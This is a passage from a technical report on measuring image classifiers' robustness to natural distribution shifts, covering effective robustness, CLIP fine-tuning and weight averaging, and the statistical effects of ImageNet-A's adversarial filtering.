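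*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second scores one point higher on the shifted set but loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses five. Ranking models by shifted accuracy therefore mixes robustness with general accuracy. Ranking them by the robustness gap doesn't fully solve this, because it assumes that models of every accuracy should lose the same number of points. Taori and colleagues instead measured how much ordinary classifiers lose at each level of standard accuracy.

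### The line and the formula

They evaluated 204 ImageNet models and plotted standard accuracy on the horizontal axis against shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. The 78 standard models were trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness. Their points lie close to a straight line once both accuracies are on the logit scale, where $\text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%. Raw accuracies cannot go above 100%, so they could not follow one sloping line over the whole range.

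The line gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with ImageNet accuracy $x$:

$$\beta(x)=\text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x)+b\big)$$

Here expit is the inverse of logit, and a regression on the standard models supplies the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the distance between its real score and that expectation:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

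Suppose that $w=1$ and $b=-2$ (invented values). A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of 1.39, so the line predicts a logit of −0.61, or 35% accuracy, on the shifted set. If the model scores 45% there, its effective robustness is 10 points. At 90% on ImageNet, the line predicts 55%. A standard model could therefore gain 10 points on ImageNet and 20 on the shifted set while its effective robustness stayed at zero.

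A technique with high effective robustness can still be unhelpful if it lowers accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted test set. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted set when the technique is added to a given model. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R had a smaller robustness gap than the plain network, but its relative robustness was −4.7 points.

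Most of the robustness techniques in the study left models on or near the line. Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception, but the gains were uneven. On ImageNet-V2, one network trained on 300 million Google images lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Effects on ImageNet-R were much larger, reaching 29.1 points among models trained on extra data and 22.7 for one adversarially trained model.

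### How far the line can be trusted

Taori and colleagues report an $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, where $r^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted test set that the fitted line accounts for. For ObjectNet, they computed ImageNet accuracy only on the classes the two datasets share.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested the pattern on more datasets, with over 3,000 trained models. They used the probit scale, which is very similar to the logit. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, changing the model size, regularisation, optimiser, training time or number of training images moved models along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods that predate deep learning fell on the same line as modern networks. A model far above the line therefore probably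 differs in some more important way.

But the pattern fails on some data. Miller and colleagues also trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. The fit therefore needs to be checked on each test set. Miller and colleagues' evidence for ImageNet models, an $R^2$ of 0.996 over 219 models, is for ImageNet-V2, a much milder shift than the four sets in this report.

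### A ResNet-101 and a CLIP model

Mayilvahanan and colleagues list a ResNet-101 and a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M in one table, which makes them a convenient pair.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.2 | 4.5 | 39.8 | 36.6 | 27.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.9 | 49.4 |
| Difference | −14.3 | +17.2 | +33.7 | +7.3 | +21.8 |

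CLIP is worse than ResNet-101 on ImageNet but better on all four shifted sets, so higher ImageNet accuracy can't explain its advantage. If ResNet-101 is typical of ImageNet classifiers, a classifier with only 62.9% accuracy on ImageNet should do worse than ResNet-101 on every set. In that case, the differences in the last row understate CLIP's effective robustness.

We can't work out how far CLIP is above the line for ImageNet-trained models from a single pair, because the pair doesn't give the line's slope and ResNet-101 might itself lie above or below the line. Mayilvahanan and colleagues put the line at roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for an ImageNet accuracy of 68.3%. The line slopes upward, so it is lower at CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 62.9%. CLIP's 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore at least 35 points above the line, although it beats ResNet-101 by only 22.

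Comparing one pair of models also can't show whether this CLIP model is unusual. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) plotted all of OpenAI's CLIP models and found that zero-shot models fall on a separate line above the one for ImageNet classifiers, so the whole family shares the advantage. The advantage varies a lot between test sets, though, and in the table above it is much smaller on ObjectNet than on the two sets of renditions.

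### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Further training on ImageNet removes much of this advantage. When OpenAI fitted a new final layer to CLIP, accuracy fell by two to five points on each of the four sets. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy fell by 12 points on ImageNet-A and nine on ImageNet-R, while ImageNet accuracy rose by almost ten. Effective robustness falls further than accuracy does, because the line predicts higher accuracy on these sets for a model with higher ImageNet accuracy.

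In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that models pretrained on larger datasets have effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lose it by the time training converges. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that a CLIP model pretrained on two billion LAION images lost accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets when fine-tuned on only a small part of ImageNet, and that changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not prevent this.

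The loss of robustness is hard to detect from ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as eight points under distribution shift. A developer choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy alone could easily pick the less robust one.

Their remedy, WiSE-FT, is to average the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ for those of the fine-tuned model, the new model has weights

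$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the images to come. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals.

It is surprising that this works, because averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starting points normally produces a network no better than chance. But fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy seems to stay high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. On ImageNet and the shifted sets, the averaged network did at least as well as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies, and at some values of $\alpha$ it beat both models.

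To find the reason, Wortsman and colleagues studied the simpler case where fine-tuning changes only the final layer, so averaging the weights amounts to averaging the two models' class scores. The two models often make different mistakes. The zero-shot model tends to have the larger margin between its top two class scores on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. When they disagree, the average therefore tends to match the prediction of the model better suited to that type of image.

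More recent methods change the fine-tuning itself. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) presents DiVE, which uses an extra set of captioned images that resembles CLIP's pretraining data. For each of these images and captions, DiVE computes the difference between the vectors produced by the original model and the model being fine-tuned. Extra loss terms push these differences to be equal, so the vectors can shift together but keep their relative positions. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives scores for WiSE-FT on the same version of CLIP.

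| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.6 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 69.1 | 60.9 | Wortsman and colleagues |
| ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 57.9 | Wortsman and colleagues |
| ViT-L/14, WiSE-FT | 86.8 | 79.9 | 89.4 | 71.1 | 64.7 | Wortsman and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 68.3 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 55.4 | 48.3 | Suzuki and colleagues |
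| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 81.3 | 37.8 | 66.1 | 53.3 | 46.1 | Suzuki and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 47.6 | 75.1 | – | 51.6 | *The Geometry of Robustness* |
| ViT-B/16, DiVE | 82.5 | 54.9 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 52.9 | Suzuki and colleagues |

For the larger model, WiSE-FT beats the zero-shot model on every set. For the smaller one, it recovers most of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R but ends about 2.5 points below the zero-shot model on both. DiVE does better, ending only 0.4 points below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and above it on the other three sets. But DiVE does not preserve all of CLIP's effective robustness, because ImageNet accuracy rose by 14 points while ImageNet-R accuracy did not rise. Among standard models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to have higher ImageNet-R accuracy.

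How much progress there has been since WiSE-FT depends on the comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a method that reaches 82.9% on ImageNet with the same ViT-B/16. Its average on the shifted sets is the highest in the paper's comparison, but only 0.2 points above that of WiSE-FT, which was almost five years old by then.

### Whether ImageNet is the right reference

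Calling CLIP "effectively robust" assumes that ImageNet accuracy is a fair measure of how well a model has learned its own training data. This is true of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, because the validation photographs are in-distribution (from the same source as the training images). But ImageNet is itself a shifted test set for a zero-shot model trained on web images. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this mismatch alone can make a model look robust.

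Shi and colleagues demonstrated this with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million images with text. When ImageNet-V2 accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lie above the ImageNet models and seem more robust. They then built a second test set from YFCC images. When accuracy on that set replaces ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the ImageNet models mostly lie above the YFCC models, even though the models and their ImageNet-V2 scores are unchanged.

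The effect also appears without image-text training. Shi and colleagues tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, the classifiers had an effective robustness of 3.9 points, which fell to 0.6 after correction for the mismatch.

The correction replaces the line with a plane. Each model gets an accuracy $x$ on ImageNet and an accuracy $y$ on a test set drawn from the web collection, and the expected shifted accuracy is

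$$\beta(x,y)=\text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

Effective robustness is again a model's actual score minus its expected score. Shi and colleagues labeled the web images by matching their captions with ImageNet class names. They fitted the plane to models trained on ImageNet, on a web collection, or on mixtures of the two.

For LAION, Shi and colleagues used 107 models and a sample of 15 million image-caption pairs. ImageNet accuracy alone explained little of the variation on ImageNet-R, with an $R^2$ of 0.22, while the two accuracies together reached 0.98. On ImageNet-Sketch, $R^2$ rose from 0.28 to 0.94. On ObjectNet, it rose only from 0.85 to 0.91, because a single line already fitted fairly well. They then applied the same line and plane to ready-made OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, which they had not used in the fit.

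| Effective robustness, in points | 15M-pair models, ImageNet only | 15M-pair models, both accuracies | OpenCLIP, ImageNet only | OpenCLIP, both accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |

Almost all of the advantage disappears. The main exception is OpenCLIP, which keeps a 7.5-point advantage on ImageNet-R. That figure is hard to interpret because the fit relied on models trained on far less data and may not extend to stronger models. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers.

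That conclusion does not change how many cartoons and sketches CLIP gets right, so a user who has cartoons to classify benefits just as much. The correction also changes what the comparison measures, because accuracy on LAION images is not a neutral measure of skill. An ImageNet classifier faces a distribution shift on those images, just as CLIP does on ImageNet. If the LAION test set contains drawings and product pictures, controlling for accuracy on it partly controls for the ability that ImageNet-R measures. A model that was robust in the ordinary sense would do well on both sets, but comparing it with the plane would not show that robustness.

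The original measure can therefore be defended as a description. Wortsman and colleagues call ImageNet the "reference distribution" for zero-shot models rather than "in-distribution". Effective robustness then means doing better than ImageNet-trained classifiers of equal ImageNet accuracy, and CLIP does, whatever the cause.

Read this way, the two results are compatible and together suggest that the advantage comes from the training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) draws that conclusion from evidence that accuracy on the pretraining set also predicts accuracy under shift. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) also supports this conclusion, finding that a CLIP model trained without renditions had effective robustness much closer to that of an ImageNet model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

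The correction also requires a test set drawn from each model's training data, so outsiders can't apply it to OpenAI's CLIP or to models trained on JFT. It is unclear how to apply it to weight-averaged models, because no single dataset represents what they learned from. For this reason, Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from their finding that WiSE-FT versions of their LAION models kept an average effective robustness of 4.7 points even with both accuracies held constant.

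### Why ImageNet-A does not fit

Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their analysis because it keeps only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which breaks the straight-line pattern. Taori and colleagues found that standard models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, scores rise by at least eight points on ImageNet-A for every point on ImageNet, so they had to fit separate lines to the models below and above it.

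Effective robustness is hard to measure on such a curve. A different prompt or set of class names can easily cause a one-point error in a model's ImageNet accuracy, and just above the bend, that changes its expected ImageNet-A score by eight points or more. Below the bend, the expected score is almost zero, so nearly everything a model gets right counts as effective robustness. The LAION-400M CLIP model, with 62.9% on ImageNet, is probably below the bend. Its 21.6% on ImageNet-A would then give it an effective robustness of about 21 points, but some of that could come from making different mistakes from ResNet-50.

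## What filtering images against one ResNet-50 does to later scores

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-A's photographs by adversarial filtering, keeping those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Every other model's score on such a set depends partly on how closely its mistakes resemble the filter model's.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues had to start with a large download from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. If they had started with ImageNet's own test set, the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no photographs.

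Hendrycks and colleagues then classified every photograph with two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They had fine-tuned one on the 200 classes, and they ignored the other's outputs for the remaining 800. Each network classified ten crops of each photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. The confidence limit removes near misses. For example, a network that gives "lynx" 40% and the correct "Persian cat" 35% (invented figures) is wrong, but a slightly different training run might have reversed the order.

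Some confusions, such as between Persian cats and lynxes, were very common, so the shortlist includes each confusion at most 15 times. Graduate students chose the final photographs from this shortlist by hand. The numbers for dragonflies fell as follows.

| Stage | Photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| Limit of 15 per confusion | 1,452 |
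| Selection by hand | 80 |

The networks removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs. Many of the photographs the students did not select were usable, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that hundreds more could have been included with more time.

### How other networks did at release

Images filtered against two networks might have been hard only for those two. Basart, one of ImageNet-A's creators, says in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that the difficulty transfers if an unseen model does not do significantly better than the filter model. Hendrycks and colleagues tested many networks trained only on ImageNet, and the results depended on the type of network. Random guessing would score 0.5% on ImageNet-A.

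| Network | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.15 |
| AlexNet | 1.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16 |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05 |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.59 |
| DeiT-small | 19.1 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 |

The newly trained ResNet-50 differs from the filter networks mainly through chance variation in training, which raised its score by only about two points. Older and smaller networks did no better. The filtered images were less difficult for Res2Net, which changes the ResNet's building blocks, and for DeiT, a vision transformer trained on heavily altered images. DeiT-small and Res2Net-50 have about as many parameters as a ResNet-50, so size alone can't explain their higher scores.

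Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to get a ResNet-50 to make different mistakes by changing its pretraining data. They pretrained one on Places365, a large collection of scenes, because earlier work suggested that such networks learn different features. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A, slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, raised the score to 11.41%. But both networks finished their training on ImageNet, which may have restored some of the usual mistakes. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A still scored below 2% on the rest.

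### The arithmetic of a filtered score

A later model's score on a filtered set is the probability that it is right given that the filter model was wrong. Let $p$ be the share of the unfiltered pool that the filter model gets right, $q$ the share that the later model gets right, and $r$ the share that both get right. The filter leaves $1-p$ of the pool, and the later model is right on $q-r$ of it, so its score is

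$$s=\frac{q-r}{1-p}$$

Suppose two models each classify 76 of 100 photographs correctly, and 68 of those are photographs both get right. Filtering against the first model leaves the 24 photographs it got wrong. The first model scores 0 on these, while the second gets 8 right, or 33%. Filtering against the second model instead would reverse the scores, because the two models are equally accurate on the full pool.

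The score can be anything from 0% to 100% for a model with the same 76% accuracy.

| How the second model's mistakes relate to the first's | Both right | Score on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 76% | 0% |
| Largely shared | 68% | 33% |
| Independent | 57.8% | 76% |
| Never on the same photograph | 52% | 100% |

If the two models' mistakes are independent, filtering doesn't change the second model's score of 76%. Filtering can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a third model gets 90% of the pool right, including everything the first model gets right. It scores 14 out of 24, or 58%, on the remaining images, while the less accurate second model scores 76%.

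Filtering images against a person would have the same effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, had two people label 600 photographs derived from ImageNet-A. The first got 79.5% right and the second 76.7%. The second correctly labeled 76 of the 123 photographs that the first got wrong. On a test set of only those 123 photographs, the first person would score 0% and the second 62%, although the first was slightly more accurate on all 600.

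ImageNet-A's filter was stricter than checking whether one model was wrong, because it kept a photograph only if two networks misclassified it on ten crops each. The formula still applies if $p$ is the share of the pool that the filter removed and $r$ is the share that the filter removed but the later model gets right. When $p$ is 89%, as for dragonflies, a later model's score rises by about nine points if it gets one more photograph right per hundred in the pool and those extra photographs all survived the filter. This is close to the slope of at least eight that Taori and colleagues measured above the bend in the ImageNet-A curve. The match is only suggestive, because they measured accuracy on ImageNet's photographs, not on the pool.

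The low scores at release also show that these networks tended to fail on the same images. If AlexNet's mistakes had been independent of the filter networks', it would have scored about as well on ImageNet-A as on the whole pool. Its score of 1.77% implies that it got nearly all the images wrong that the ResNet-50s had clearly failed on.

### How much of the rise could come from different mistakes

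Some of the rise on ImageNet-A, to 77.2% for the largest CLIP model and 92.6% for PE-Core, may come from making different mistakes from a ResNet-50. The formula puts a limit on how much, given one assumption: that a later model is no better on the photographs a ResNet-50 fails on than on the rest of the pool. In that case its score on ImageNet-A can't exceed its accuracy on the pool, so PE-Core would get at least 92.6% of the pool right. (This ignores the selection by hand, which favoured clear photographs and may have raised the scores.)

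The assumption seems reasonable, because some photographs are hard for almost everyone. Li and colleagues found that networks did best on images that two people both recognised and worst on images that neither person recognised.

But 92.6% on the pool might not be far above a ResNet-50. For dragonflies, the filter networks' accuracy was at most 89%, since the filter discarded everything they got right. In the extreme case where models make mistakes independently, a lead of about four points on the pool could therefore produce scores of 0% and 92.6% on ImageNet-A. CLIP's 77.2% would not require any lead. Fully independent mistakes are unlikely, so the true leads are probably larger, but we can't tell by how much from ImageNet-A scores alone.

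Three kinds of evidence would help to separate greater ability from different mistakes:

- Running a ResNet-50 and a newer model on all the downloaded photographs, including the ones that the filter removed, would give $p$, $q$ and $r$ directly.
- Filtering the same pool against the newer model and testing the ResNet-50 on what is left would show whether the advantage is mutual. In the example with 76% each, both models score 33% on the other's failures. If the newer model gets 90% of the pool right and shares 74 points of that with the ResNet-50, it scores 67% on the ResNet-50's failures, while the ResNet-50 scores only 20% on its failures.
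- Repeating the filter with several unrelated networks would show how far a model's score depends on the choice of filter.

Ordinary score tables are no substitute, because they give each model's accuracy but not the overlap between two models' correct answers.

ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch provide a partial check, because none of them was built by keeping only the images that a model got wrong. PE-Core still beats ResNet-101 on them by 52, 57 and 49 points. The newer models are therefore much better at recognising objects in unfamiliar images, however much the filter contributes to the gap on ImageNet-A. The filter does distort the size of that gap. ResNet-101 is closely related to the filter networks, so part of its shortfall on ImageNet-A comes from the filtering rather than from a difference in ability.

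Taori and colleagues note that models recover lost accuracy more slowly on unfiltered sets than on filtered ones. They compare ImageNet-A with Swag, an adversarially filtered test of commonsense reasoning in language. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later BERT, a new type of language model, scored 86%. They take both cases as evidence that filtering can produce sets that are hard only for an existing class of models.

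ImageNet-A scores also vary between networks that seem alike. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports 20.6% for EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network with 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Li and colleagues report 38.1% for an EfficientNet-B7 with the same ImageNet accuracy. The two teams may have used different training techniques, image sizes or class lists. This 17.5-point difference makes small leads on ImageNet-A hard to interpret when the scores come from different papers.

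### Large backgrounds and small objects

The photographs that survived the filter are ones a ResNet-50 misclassified. Li and colleagues compared them with ImageNet's and saw more clutter, smaller objects and stranger settings, such as stingrays lying on a shore. They then took 100 photographs at random and mapped which regions most influenced the predictions of another convolutional network, ResNeXt-50. In about 70% of the photographs it got wrong, the influential regions did not overlap with the object.

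One test of whether the background causes the mistakes used object detectors, which draw boxes around possible objects and classify the contents of each. The class of the most confident box counted as the answer. EfficientNet-B7 was applied, without retraining, to 20 boxes proposed by a separate detector. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 38.1% to 45.7%, and the accuracy of a version with better training rose from 44.7% to 54.0%.

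Ten volunteers also cropped the objects by hand. They dropped 127 photographs that showed several classes or that they couldn't recognise even with the label, which left 7,373.

| Network | Whole photograph | Object cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7, better training | 44.7 | 59.6 |

Cropping removes the background and makes the object fill more of the input. Li and colleagues separated these effects by giving ResNet-50 the cropped objects at roughly their original size. Accuracy was 16.9%, so they attribute about 17 points to removing the background and another eight to enlarging the object.

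The 17-point gain from cropping is probably a somewhat high estimate of the background's effect. This ResNet-50's score of exactly zero suggests that it was one of the filter networks or had the same weights. The filter chose photographs that network misclassified, so almost any change to the network or the image could produce a few correct answers. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on the uncropped photographs, and Li and colleagues' own ResNet-50 scored 3.9% after further training on larger images. But these gains are much smaller than 17 points, and cropping also helped networks that weren't used in the filter, so the effect of the background seems real.

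Much of ImageNet-A's difficulty therefore lies in finding the object. A model can score higher by coping better with clutter or using larger input images, without getting better at recognising unusual-looking objects. Finding objects is still useful, and Li and colleagues agree that an ideal classifier should tolerate unusual backgrounds. They mainly criticise the use of photographs with several objects, because a single label is a poor test for these.

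ImageNet-A-Plus is a second set, built to measure recognition with less influence from the background. It leaves out very small objects and crops the remaining images so that the object fills about as much of the picture as in ImageNet. The better EfficientNet-B7 scored 49.6% on its 3,286 images, against 35.5% on the original versions of the same photographs. The two people who labelled a sample of the set did far better, so background did not explain all the errors of networks of that period. Like ImageNet-A, the set excludes images that a ResNet-50 gets right, so it has the same statistical bias.

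### The case for filtering, and its effect on rankings

Filtering is useful because it tends to remove images that classifiers get right through shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associate snow with shovels, feeders with hummingbirds and dumpsters with garbage trucks. A network can therefore label an ordinary photograph of a shovel in snow correctly by relying on the snow. A later model that does well on the remaining images may make different mistakes from ResNet-50 because it no longer relies on those shortcuts, which would be a real improvement. But it could still rely on other shortcuts that a filter based on ResNet-50 would not expose.

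Le Bras and colleagues developed this argument with AFLite, a filtering algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) had introduced for language data. AFLite first trains a network on a small part of the data and uses it to turn every other example into a vector. It then repeatedly splits these examples at random, trains a simple classifier on one part and uses it to predict the labels of the other. An example's predictability is the share of its predicted labels that are correct. AFLite removes the most predictable examples and repeats the process on the rest, until it reaches a set size or no example is predictable enough to remove. It discards the easiest examples, unlike ImageNet-A's filter, which keeps only the hardest.

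The best evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts comes from models trained on the data it keeps. Le Bras and colleagues used it to filter SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first. They then tested language models on a separate dataset designed to catch reliance on shared words and phrases. Training on the remaining third of SNLI instead of all of it raised accuracy on the three parts of that test from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%.

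Filtering training photographs with AFLite gave a small benefit on ImageNet-A. An EfficientNet-B7 trained on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet.

Filtering also removes examples that are easy for good reasons. A stricter filter on SNLI lowered the best model's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%, but it also lowered human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that losing genuinely easy examples may be a limitation of any model-based filter.

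Sets filtered this way may not rank models fairly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to the test portions of four language datasets, using 18 models in turn as the filter. Stronger filter models generally lowered all models' scores, but the ranking changed with the choice of filter. When a model was tested on a set filtered with the same pretrained network, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The filters also tended to keep examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so wrong or ambiguous labels may collect in a filtered set.

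Some of the reordering was probably noise. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores are so close together and not far above chance, a few examples can change the order. The order changed less on the two datasets where scores stayed further from chance, and stronger models still tended to score higher there.

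Le Bras and colleagues found more reassuring results for images. They filtered ImageNet using AFLite with EfficientNet-B7, then compared eight networks from two families. When trained on the filtered data and tested on filtered validation photographs, the networks ranked in exactly the same order as when trained on a random 40% of ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 still ranked first, even though it was used for the filtering. But eight networks is a small sample, and AFLite is gentler than ImageNet-A's filter.

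ImageNet-A is probably fairer for comparing PE-Core with SigLIP 2 than for comparing either with a ResNet, since neither is closely related to a ResNet-50. Models fine-tuned on ImageNet are harder to judge, because they learn from the same photographs as the filter networks and may learn some of the same mistakes. Fine-tuning lowered the larger CLIP model's accuracy about twice as much on ImageNet-A as on ObjectNet, as we would expect if it had learned those mistakes. But accuracy on ImageNet-R, which had no such filter, fell about three-quarters as much as on ImageNet-A, so most of the ImageNet-A drop may have another cause.

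## Training experiments that vary the data, the captions and the model

Adversarial filtering cannot explain the gains on ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, so those gains must come from how developers trained the newer models. But a CLIP model differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways, and comparing their scores can't show which differences produced the gains. Researchers have therefore trained new models, varying one factor at a time.

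Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness (how far its accuracy on shifted images lies above the line for ImageNet-trained models):

- the size of the training set, 400 million images
- the training distribution, meaning the kinds of images in the set and their proportions
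- the use of captions during training
- the use of text prompts at test time
- the contrastive loss

They ruled out training set size by citing earlier experiments, including those of Miller and colleagues, in which training on less data lowered models' accuracy but kept them on the same trend line.

### The same photographs with captions and with labels

Testing the effect of captions requires images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, where their uploaders had written titles, descriptions and tags. Fang and colleagues started from 14.2 million web addresses in an older ImageNet release, kept the 642,147 that pointed to Flickr and belonged to the usual 1,000 classes, and retrieved the text. They then removed images outside the standard training set and captions with profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions,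 has 463,622 images, more than a third of ImageNet's training set. For 94% of them, the class name appears in the text.

They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and captions, and the same image encoder with an ordinary classification layer on the images and labels. Training on captions gave lower ImageNet accuracy (31.5%) than training on labels (48.7%). Training on subsets makes it possible to compare models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

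| Trained on | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 20% | 22.8 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Captions | 60% | 23.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Labels | 30% | 29.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Captions | 100% | 31.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text encoder | 100% | 38.3 | 3.1 | 15.5 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
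| Labels | 60% | 41.2 | 2.9 | 16.7 | 11.2 | 7.2 |

When caption-trained and label-trained models both score about 23% on ImageNet, their accuracy is nearly the same on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The caption-trained models do slightly better on ObjectNet and slightly worse on ImageNet-Sketch, and this pattern holds further down the table. Differences of one or two points could come from the training recipes, which used different optimisers. Extra cropping and mirroring alone raised the fully label-trained model's ObjectNet accuracy from 15.8% to 18.7%.

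None of these models comes close to a web-trained CLIP. The LAION-400M version, for example, scores 73.5% on ImageNet-R.

To test whether a text encoder trained on fewer than half a million captions was too weak to help, Fang and colleagues replaced it with OpenAI's trained text encoder, whose weights they kept frozen. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but accuracy on the shifted sets rose only about as much as the line predicts.

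Replacing each caption with a template such as "A photo of a payphone" raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5%, so the extra words in the Flickr captions had apparently made the classes harder to learn. The model trained on these templates scored 17.4% on ImageNet-R, compared with 21.5% for the model trained on labels. Contrastive training on image-text pairs therefore gave no robustness advantage when the text contained only the label.

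### Removing the language model and changing the prompts

CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, whose images come from Flickr, are more robust than ImageNet classifiers. Fang and colleagues tested whether this advantage would remain without a language model. They started with a vision transformer trained on YFCC's images alone with SimCLR, which trains a network to match two altered versions of the same image. They then gave an ImageNet label to each image whose title or description contained the name of exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on these images, which made up only 11.4% of the dataset.

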